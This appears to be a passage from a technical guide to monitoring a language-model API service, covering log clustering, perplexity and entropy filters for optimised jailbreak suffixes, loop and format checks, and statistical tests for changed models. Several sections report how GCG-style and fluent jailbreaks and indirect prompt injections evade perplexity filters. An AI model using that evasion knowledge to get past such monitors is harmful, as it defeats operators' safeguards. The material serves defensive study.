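K-means is a common algorithm for this. The operator chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. With 20 clusters, the average cluster at the example service would hold 10,000 of the day's requests, and the reminders might disappear into a general group of business letters. With 2,000 clusters, the average would be 100 requests, and the reminders might be divided among dozens of clusters. Grouping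 small clusters into larger ones lets the analyst look at both levels.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this for conversations with its Claude models, and described it publicly in December 2024. It has four main steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. An embedding model converts the summaries into embeddings, and k-means groups them.
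3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and gives it a name and a description.
4. The system combines similar clusters into broader ones, so that analysts can browse from general subjects to specific ones.

Clio hides clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, which protects individual users but prevents it from showing an analyst an isolated strange conversation. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the network stood out as a violation.

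Two open-source Python projects, OpenClio and Kura, follow the same general design. Operators can run them on their own logs with language models of their choice, but have to check for themselves whether those models leave names and account numbers out of the summaries.

Summaries solve the problem of the shop's standing instructions, because a summary can describe only what the shopper wanted. They also remove differences in wording, so differently phrased reminders end up close together. But summarizing may also remove the identical template that connects 40 accounts, so the operator should keep the original embeddings too if its privacy rules allow it.

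Each summary requires a call to a language model. At the prices assumed earlier, with 1,300 input tokens and 50 output tokens per request, summarising all 200,000 requests would cost about $620 a day. A random sample of 10,000 would cost about $31 a day and include about 180 of the payment reminders, enough to form a cluster.

To find new groups, the operator can keep the cluster centres from an earlier month and count how many of today's texts fall nearest to each one. For example, the fraudsters would raise a cluster of payment reminders from its normal 1,000 requests a day to 4,600. Texts on an entirely new subject lie far from all the old centres, so the operator can collect them over several days and cluster them separately. HDBSCAN, which is also open-source, suits this second task because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and leaves isolated texts ungrouped.

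Legitimate use can also make a cluster grow, so growth is only a reason to investigate. Payment reminders become more common at the end of a quarter, and a popular new product can create a cluster overnight. To help decide which clusters to read, an analyst can check how many keys are behind the growth, how old their accounts are and how those accounts are linked. In the fraudsters' case, nearly all the growth would come from 40 accounts sending almost the same letter.

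## Token probabilities, repetition and other surface signals

Simple measurements of the text catch the damaged copy of the main model at the example service better than embeddings, which work poorly for this. A short program can measure how predictable a text is, how much of it repeats and whether it stops mid-sentence, without analyzing what the text means.

### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted the tokens that actually came. For a text of *t* tokens,

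perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ t) × Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. The quantity −ln p(i) is the token's surprise, measured in nats. It is about 0.7 for a token with a probability of one half and about 8 for a token with a probability of 1 in 3,000. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the text was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

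The model that computes perplexity can be much smaller than the one that answers the request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, an open model from 2019 that runs on an ordinary computer. They wanted to detect a new kind of jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string of tokens, gibberish in the early attacks, that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it.

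Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats, followed by 20 garbled tokens with an average of 8. The average over the whole prompt is 3 nats per token, so its perplexity is e³, or about 20. Without the garbled part it would be e², or about 7, and customers' prompts may well differ by that much. A window that covers only the garbled part has a perplexity of e⁸, or about 2,980. Windows matter more in longer prompts. After 1,000 ordinary tokens, the same 20 garbled ones raise the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 7.4 to 8.3.

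The window should be shorter than the garbled string the operator wants to detect. If 20-token windows are laid end to end, one may be half ordinary and half garbled, with an average of 5 nats and a perplexity of only 148. With 10-token windows, at least one always falls entirely inside the garbled part. But a single rare surname can dominate the average in a very short window, so the operator needs a higher threshold.

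### The filters of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG, the best-known search method, and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90 per cent of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, and many of these were very short. The attacks are always fairly long, because GCG adds its string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On the test data it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. It also needed labelled attacks for training.

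In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested plain perplexity thresholds, one for the whole prompt and one for 10-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest value found among openly harmful requests without an attack string. Both filters caught practically every GCG attack on five open models. On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6 per cent of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9 per cent, with a rate of 16 per cent for the windowed filter on one model. At the example service, 9 per cent would mean 18,000 alerts a day. Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed", but think it could help identify malicious users.

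They also gave the search program a second goal of keeping perplexity low. Nearly all the resulting attacks passed the filter for whole prompts, but only 20 per cent passed the windowed one. When they gave low perplexity more weight, the attacks stopped working.

### Tests against more fluent attacks

Newer search methods produce strings that read almost like normal text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for the e-mails an assistant reads on a user's behalf. With 20-token windows, the filter detected 81 per cent of garbled attacks without flagging any harmless e-mail, and 90.5 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It did poorly on attacks in readable language. There may have been so few false positives because the harmless texts were all e-mails, a narrower mix than the instructions Jain and colleagues used.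 These figures come from work on Gemini 1.5. On Gemini 2.0, garbled attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time despite a perplexity filter, so an operator should repeat such tests for each new model.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods. To make detection hard, they chose 1,012 harmless prompts with about the same range of perplexities as the more fluent attacks.

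Their own detector uses entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, regardless of which token actually follows. The detector computes the median and MAD of the entropy over the service's standing instructions, then uses them to convert the entropy at each token of the user's message to a robust z-score. It adds up these scores with the CUSUM from the section on statistical baselines.

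| Score | AUROC, range over six open models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46–0.51 |
| Highest window, with the best window size for each model | 0.77–0.91 |
| CUSUM of entropy | 0.82–0.91 |

The first row follows from the choice of harmless prompts. The best window size was 1, 10 or 15 tokens depending on the model, so an operator can't just copy someone else's setting. On one model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran the CUSUM on each token's surprise instead of its entropy, and the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Accumulating the signal therefore seems to matter more than which signal is used.

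The results are weaker than they look. On the same model, at the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, one in five flagged prompts was harmless, although half the prompts in the test were attacks. This implies that the detector flagged roughly one in five harmless prompts. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold on four kinds of attack and tested it on the fifth, the CUSUM did no better than windows. They suggest using it to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a separate test with mostly harmless traffic, this reduced the classifier's work by 17 to 22 per cent.

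### Fluent harm and harmless noise

Fluent harmful text has ordinary perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that succeeded. The example service's payment reminders would almost certainly pass too, since polite business letters are easy to predict.

Plenty of harmless text has high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found high values for program code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English and words in other languages. Pasted data can score even higher. A random five-digit order number carries ln(100,000), or 11.5, nats of surprise on average, even for a perfect model. If the model splits each number into two tokens, a pasted list of order numbers has a perplexity of about 316. All the working attacks that Alon and Kamfonas generated scored above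 200, so the list would fall in the same range.

The operator can reduce these false alarms by comparing the logarithm of each prompt's perplexity with the usual values for the same API key. A software company that always sends code then has a high median, so its next piece of code looks normal. A customer who starts writing in Basque still triggers an alert, particularly if the scoring model was trained mostly on English.

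### Repetition and compression

Repetition lowers perplexity because a model can easily predict a pattern that has already appeared several times. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that ended in 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18. A filter for high perplexity would therefore miss the damaged copy's repeated sentences. Counting repeated phrases is simpler and needs no model.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives a formula based on four-grams, which are runs of four consecutive words or punctuation marks:

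repetition score = 1 − (number of different four-grams ÷ number of all four-grams)

Its rule flags a text with at least eight four-grams and a score of 0.5 or more, where the score is the share of four-grams that repeat earlier ones. For example, "Your parcel is on its way." has seven tokens if the full stop counts as one. Five copies in a row make 35 tokens and 32 overlapping four-grams, of which seven are different, so the score is 1 − 7 ÷ 32, or 0.78. Two copies score 0.36 and three score 0.61, so the rule would flag a text with three copies but not one with two.

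This formula can miss a loop that starts late in an answer. If an answer has 3,000 normal words and then repeats a 15-word sentence 20 times, the score for the whole answer is about 0.09, while the score for the last 200 words is 0.92. An operator can catch such loops by checking the end of each answer separately. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) checks whether the text ends with a unit of 8 to 120 characters that occurs at least four times in a row. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) instead finds the most frequent phrase for each length from 4 to 16 tokens, uses the usual distance between its occurrences to guess the repeating segment, and measures how much of the text that segment covers.

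Compression also reveals repetition, including longer patterns that nobody thought to count. *LoopGuard* (2026) divides the compressed size of an answer by its original size, so a low ratio means the text is repetitive. Python's built-in `zlib` can do the compression. A 100-character sentence repeated 200 times shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size, whereas a page of ordinary English shrinks to perhaps half. Very short answers barely shrink, so the operator should compare answers of similar length. LoopGuard flags an answer as a loop only if it also has a small share of distinct words and a length close to the output limit, so it does not flag short repetitive answers.

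None of these scores can distinguish a fault from a legitimate table, a song with a refrain or a block of similar code. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which long answers contained a real loop, then checked the labels in their test data by hand.

De Negri and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models and found loops in a few per cent of the answers. A rule that flagged every answer that reached the limit of 4,096 tokens separated loops from normal answers almost perfectly, partly because they counted only loops that lasted until the limit. The rule should still work for the damaged copy, whose loops also run to the limit, but the company will have paid for all 4,096 tokens before an answer is flagged.

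Stopping a loop before it starts would take a more elaborate method. De Negri and colleagues tested formulas based on repeated phrases or on the model's confidence, and none gave advance warning much more often than random alarms would. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better. On two of the three models, their first alarm typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, at a threshold set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of normal answers. At that rate, the example service could wrongly interrupt nearly 10,000 answers a day. Stopping an answer once a sentence has occurred five times in a row is much safer and still saves most of the tokens.

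### Length, endings and format

Some faults leave even plainer traces in the output:

| Check | Fault it can catch | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer far longer or shorter than usual for the key | A loop, or a model that gives up early | The customer now wants longer reports |
| Finish reason `length`, or a bracket or code block left open | A truncated answer | The customer chose a low output limit |
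| JSON that doesn't parse or lacks a required field | Output that breaks the customer's software | The customer changed the format |
| Empty answer | A failed or blocked response | The model made a tool call instead of writing text |

Python's `json` module shows whether an answer parses as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the open-source package `jsonschema` checks it against a list of required fields and types. A valid format doesn't make the content correct. If the shop's assistant looks up the wrong order, the tool call still passes as long as the order field contains a number.

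These checks work best as rates for each copy of the model. If 0.2 per cent of answers normally reach the limit, a healthy copy produces about 20 such answers a day and the damaged one more than 300. The operator should count truncated answers separately from other parsing errors, since cutting off a JSON answer nearly always makes it invalid.

### Unexpected languages and refusals

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) checks for this by splitting an answer into lines, identifying the language of each line with the open-source tool fastText, and comparing it with the language the user wanted. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also looks at the Unicode characters in each token, which can reveal Chinese characters in an English answer but can't distinguish English from Spanish. For single words, *Large Language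 Models are Easily Confused* (2024) uses another open-source tool, Lingua, because it is more accurate. Lingua covers 75 languages and fastText covers 176, so the study uses fastText for languages Lingua doesn't cover.

A line in the wrong language could be routine from one model and a sign of a fault from another. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B often slipped into English, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. A change of language can also reveal a stolen key. If the accounting firm's answers have always been in English, 400 translations into other languages would stand out without computing any embeddings.

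Refusals are harder to count. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" takes very little compute, but it misses refusals in other languages. It also flags the shop's assistant whenever it correctly tells a shopper that an order is too old for a refund. *SafeDream* (2026) uses WildGuard, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to recognise refusals. Running it on every answer would take a lot of compute, so the example service might label a random sample of each key's answers.

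A rise in refusals under one key may mean someone is testing what the model will allow, whereas a rise under all keys suggests an update has made the model too cautious. A sudden fall is also worth checking, because a safeguard may have stopped working. The operator can track all these rates with the hourly baselines described earlier.

### Access to token probabilities

The checks for repetition, compression, language, format and refusals need only the text, plus the finish reason if the log has it. Perplexity also needs only the text if the operator runs a separate scoring model such as GPT-2. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the operator should score only the newest message of a long input, as with embeddings.

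An operator who hosts the answering model can record its confidence with little extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities. Some hosted services return the probabilities of each output token and a few alternatives, which can also help detect a changed model, while others return only text. Probabilities for the customer's input tokens are often unavailable. Entropy needs the most data, because calculating it requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that operators without this access might estimate the model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same prompt, but they leave that problem open. Operators would also have to pay for every additional sample.

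## Tests for a change in a model's output distribution

A model can get worse without producing any answers that look broken. Suppose the update at the example service had only made the damaged copy's answers slightly shorter and slightly worse, with no loops. Each answer would pass the checks for repetition, format and length. The operator could still find the damage by collecting many answers from before and after the update and testing whether both sets could have come from the same model.

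### Live answers and fixed probes

Comparing answers to customers' real requests, for example last week's against this week's, takes the least extra work because it needs only the log. It also covers whatever customers use the assistant for. But answers also change when requests change. When the online shop holds a sale, more shoppers ask about returns, and the assistant's answers get longer although the model is the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, such as the system that retrieves documents for the model, its tools, and its refusal policy.

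The operator can instead send probes, a fixed set of prompts repeated with the same settings. The prompts never change, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. Probes cost money, and they test only the kinds of request they contain.

If the gateway spreads requests at random, a sale affects all 20 copies of the main model alike, so comparing the copies, as in the earlier sections, also separates the two causes. The comparison fails if the gateway keeps each customer on one copy, or if all 20 copies receive the same faulty update.

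### Degraded answers from Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Start | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
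| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

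Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers, and initial releases to a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

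User complaints, which began in early August, revealed the faults. Anthropic could not easily tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Evaluating those systems matters for the routing fault because a test on a correctly configured server would have missed it.

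A second episode, in the spring of 2026, came from the software around the model, not the model servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and an instruction to keep answers short. Probes sent straight to the model would have missed all three. Internal evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first, although a broader set later showed that the instruction had lowered one score by 3 per cent. An operator's probes should therefore pass through the same software, settings and standing instructions as customers' requests.

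### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two sets of answers, the operator needs a measure of the distance between them. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should resemble the answers in the other set as much as it resembles those in its own. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

MMD = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

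The averages within a set leave out the comparison of an answer with itself. The similarity function, called a kernel, can be very simple. One choice is

k(y, y′) = number of positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token

Suppose a probe asks for a delivery notice of four words, and each word is one token. The operator has four answers from last week and four from today:

| Last week | Today |
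|---|---|
| Your parcel left Monday | Your parcel ships Friday |
| Your parcel left yesterday | Your parcel ships tomorrow |
| Your parcel left early | Your parcel ships soon |
| Your parcel left today | Your parcel ships tonight |

Any two answers in the same column match in three positions, and answers in different columns match in two. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

A permutation test shows whether 2 is large. If the model has not changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give similar values. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two sets of four:

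| Division | Number of ways | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| The original sets, in either order | 2 | 2.00 |
| Three answers from one week and one from the other in each set | 32 | 0.25 |
| Two answers from each week in both sets | 36 | −0.33 |

The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the observed one. Here it is 2 ÷ 70, or 0.029. At a significance level of 5 per cent, the operator would conclude that the model has changed. With hundreds of answers, there are too many divisions to list, so a program shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times.

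This kernel depends on word order, so "Today your parcel left" has no matches with "Your parcel left today", although the two mean the same. This is often acceptable for detecting a changed model, since a change in habitual wording is also evidence that the model has changed.

### Results of Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this kernel in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that host open models serve the model they advertise. In their standard test, the model receives 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and continues each one for up to 50 tokens. They collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each of two sources and compare only answers to the same prompt. They keep the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at 1, so the model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

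The test was first tried on known changes to five open models. Some versions were quantised, meaning their numbers were stored with fewer bits to save memory, and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test's median power, or the share of real changes it detected, was 77.4 per cent at a significance level of 5 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. A version of the test with a kernel that counted only identical answers did worse, because long answers are rarely identical.

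The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were all computer code and the probes were Wikipedia fragments, so an operator doesn't have to guess which subject an update will affect. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect, with a power of 100 per cent except for pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75 per cent.

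In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

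A large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints. Some pairs of versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways, so the MMD between them was high even though their accuracy was about the same.

### Small changes and mixed traffic

A year later, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got far weaker results with the same kind of test. For smaller models quantised to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the power of random guessing at that significance level. Two differences may explain part of the gap. They tested only 8-bit quantisation, whereas the earlier median included 4-bit versions and watermarks, and they used permutation p-values, which Gao and colleagues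 had warned can reduce power.

The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when only 20 per cent of the answers came from the quantised model and the rest from the unquantised one. Twenty per cent is close to the share of requests affected in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault. In the example service, the damaged copy handles only 5 per cent of the main model's traffic, so probes sent to the shared address would mostly reach healthy copies. The operator should send a full set of probes to each copy separately.

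Other checks on the text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models' answers from the originals' answers, and the classifiers were about 50 per cent accurate. Most quantised models also scored nearly the same as their originals on standard benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in inference software, the programs that run the model, can cause false results. For MMD, they rely on Gao and colleagues' data instead of a new experiment, and their example provider, Together AI, passed all the tests in that data. But their own measurements support the general concern. They sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same two models, all set to choose the most probable token every time, and the outputs never matched exactly. Token probabilities also differed slightly between two popular inference programs and between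 two types of graphics processor. An operator should therefore compare a copy with its own earlier answers where possible and collect a new reference set after each planned software or hardware upgrade.

### Log probability tracking

Detecting a small change from sampled answers takes many samples. Suppose a model begins its answer to a probe with "I" 61 per cent of the time, and an update lowers this to 54 per cent. The operator would need about 400 answers from each period before the difference exceeded two standard errors. If the service returns token probabilities, a few requests may be enough.

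Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a probe that consists of the letter "x" and ask for a single token of output. Many services that return probabilities give the logarithms for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The test works as follows:

1. Send the probe several times in each period, for example ten times.
2. Average the log probability of each token within each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
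3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences.
4. Shuffle the responses between the periods to obtain a p-value, as with MMD.

For three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| First token | Average last week | Average this week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| The | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| Hello | −2.90 | −3.20 | 0.30 |

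The test statistic is (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.30) ÷ 3, or 0.19. Several requests are necessary because log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged. Inference programs process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the rounding of the results. A service may also send successive requests to different processors.

A single token can reveal a change because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights, which affects its output even for an irrelevant prompt such as "x". To measure this, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The alterations included fine-tuning, random noise and the removal of some weights, each at several strengths.

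| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD with 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The claimed thousandfold saving is the ratio of $146 to $0.14. These costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 price and one answer per prompt every hour, so a test on ten new samples uses ten hours of data. Running a complete test every hour would cost several times as much with any of the three methods, but the ratio would be about the same.

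The tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It could also detect the removal of about 0.1 per cent of the weights, whereas MMD was reliable only when half of them were removed. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. After one step, LoRA had changed one of the models about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

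Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. So the number of false alarms is unknown, although the threshold was strict. A change had to exceed the endpoint's recent average by at least 12 standard deviations.

The method is so sensitive that a harmless change of graphics processor can raise the same alert as a damaged model, so an operator can't tell from an alert alone whether answers have become worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap first check and running a more thorough test after each alert. The method can also miss some faults. A setting that makes the model stop earlier may leave the first token unchanged, and Anthropic's token-selection fault might not have shown up in log probabilities if the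 server computed them before choosing a token.

### Probes without log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT, a method for endpoints that do not. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

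At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. With a near-tie, tiny rounding differences decide which of the two tokens wins, and repeated requests give both. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which one token wins every time. The operator can find and use such prompts in three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
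2. Choose five of them and collect 50 answers to each as a reference.
3. At each later check, collect three answers to each and measure how far the shares of the tokens have moved.

The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer. Suppose the reference for one prompt is 52 per cent "Yes" and 48 per cent "No", and three new answers are all "No". The distance is (0.52 + 0.52) ÷ 2, or 0.52. This is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give three identical answers about a quarter of the time. If all five prompts have similar shares, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to every prompt only about one time in a thousand.

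B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 on an extended version of the earlier benchmark, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best version of MMD cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, the basis for the claimed thirtyfold saving. B3IT was almost as accurate as log probability tracking. Its AUROC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

In a 23-day live trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one suitable prompt, although some needed extra reasoning tokens for every request. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible word comes too late.

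B3IT also depends on small random variation in the service. An operator whose software gives identical results every time may find no suitable prompts, but can then check whether the answers to ordinary probes have changed.

### Replaying answers with the same random seed

An operator with a trusted copy of the model can test real traffic without confusing a change in users with a change in the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing each logged answer with what the trusted copy would have generated from the same prompt.

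This only works if the randomness is also the same. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. With the seed, the prompt and the answer, the trusted copy can recompute the totals at each position. The anomaly score for a token is

δ = highest total − total of the token in the logged answer

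If the logged token is the one the trusted copy would have chosen, δ is 0. Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 5.50 for "parcel" and 5.45 for "order", and the log contains "order". Then δ is 0.05, which could easily be due to rounding. A logged token with a total of 3.0 would give a δ of 2.5, which is much harder to explain. The operator caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in tests with correctly configured models. The method identified 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, and it also detected a wrong seed and simulated software bugs. Because it checks how tokens are chosen as well as how their probabilities are computed, it is suited to detecting faults like Anthropic's token-selection bug. Small changes are harder to detect when the trusted copy runs on different hardware. With one model on two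 kinds of graphics processor, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The example service could keep one healthy copy as a reference and replay a few thousand tokens a day from each of the 20 copies. Checking an existing answer is faster than writing one, because the model can process all of the answer's tokens together. But the operator has to store the prompts, answers and seeds, which many logging policies forbid. Customers of an outside service rarely have the seeds. If the model is open, they can instead send probes at a temperature of 0, which involves no random noise, and replay the answers on their own copy.

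### Why daily tests raise false alarms

At a significance level of 5 per cent, an unchanged model fails one test in 20 on average. If the operator tests one unchanged copy of the model every day for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. An operator who tests 20 such copies every day should expect about one false alarm a day.

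Testing after every new answer is also risky because it can raise false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem in systems where one language model grades another's answers. An ordinary z-test, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from another. In streams with a real change, some alarms came before the change. A calibrated test related to CUSUM kept false alarms under control but missed a slight, real change in how leniently the grader scored.

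The operator could use a much stricter significance level each day, such as 0.05 ÷ 365, but each daily test would then miss more real changes. A sequential test instead combines evidence across days and lets the operator check the result at any time.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat this as a game of betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. In each round, the old and the current model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates both answers, for example for toxicity. The wealth is then multiplied by

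S = 1 + φ(old score) − φ(current score)

where φ is a small neural network with outputs between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns from earlier rounds to give higher values to the old model's scores than to the current model's. If nothing has changed, the two values are equal on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no strategy can be expected to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that in such a game the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alert at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole test, however often someone checks.

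If the model has changed and φ is typically 0.1 for the old scores and −0.1 for the new ones, each round multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the wealth passes 20 after 17 rounds. If the model has not changed, a 20 per cent gain is as likely as a 20 per cent loss, and one of each leaves 96 per cent of the wealth (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

The operator can also tolerate small changes by dividing each multiplier by e^ε. With ε = 0.05, the multiplier of 1.2 becomes 1.14, and detection takes 23 rounds. If the original multiplier is below about 1.05, the wealth shrinks and no alert follows. This makes the test more useful than log probability tracking for an operator who expects regular updates and wants alerts only for substantial changes.

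Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models after using fine-tuning to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 answers, it detected nearly 80 per cent of the least altered versions of Llama 3, and it needed only hundreds of answers to detect larger changes. The false positive rate stayed below 5 per cent. The test only detects changes in the behaviour that the operator scores, so a toxicity score won't show that a model has become worse at arithmetic.

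### Continuous monitoring

A single sequential test is less suitable for a monitor that runs for years. After months without a change, the gambler may have lost nearly everything, and a later change would first have to make up those losses. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, solve this by starting a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every observation and adding up everyone's wealth:

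M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λ × r(t))

Here λ is the size of the bet and r(t) is the return. The return is the new answer's score minus the average score of a calibration set of answers from before monitoring began. The monitor learns the scoring rule from earlier answers, for example by training a classifier on their embeddings, so the operator doesn't have to predict what kind of change will occur.

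The guarantee also differs in that it sets a minimum for the average number of answers before a false alarm. With an alert threshold of 100,000, that average is at least about 100,000 answers, or 100 days at 1,000 answers a day from one copy. If each bet gained 20 per cent after a real change, the total would pass 100,000 after 54 answers and 500 after 25, so a threshold 200 times as high only about doubles the delay. Detection would take longer in practice, because real bets sometimes lose and the monitor needs time to learn what has changed.

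The guarantee strictly holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. It also requires answers to be independent and to come from one stable distribution, which isn't true of live traffic when customers change what they ask. To monitor only the model, an operator can run the same procedure on answers to probes.

### Open-source drift libraries

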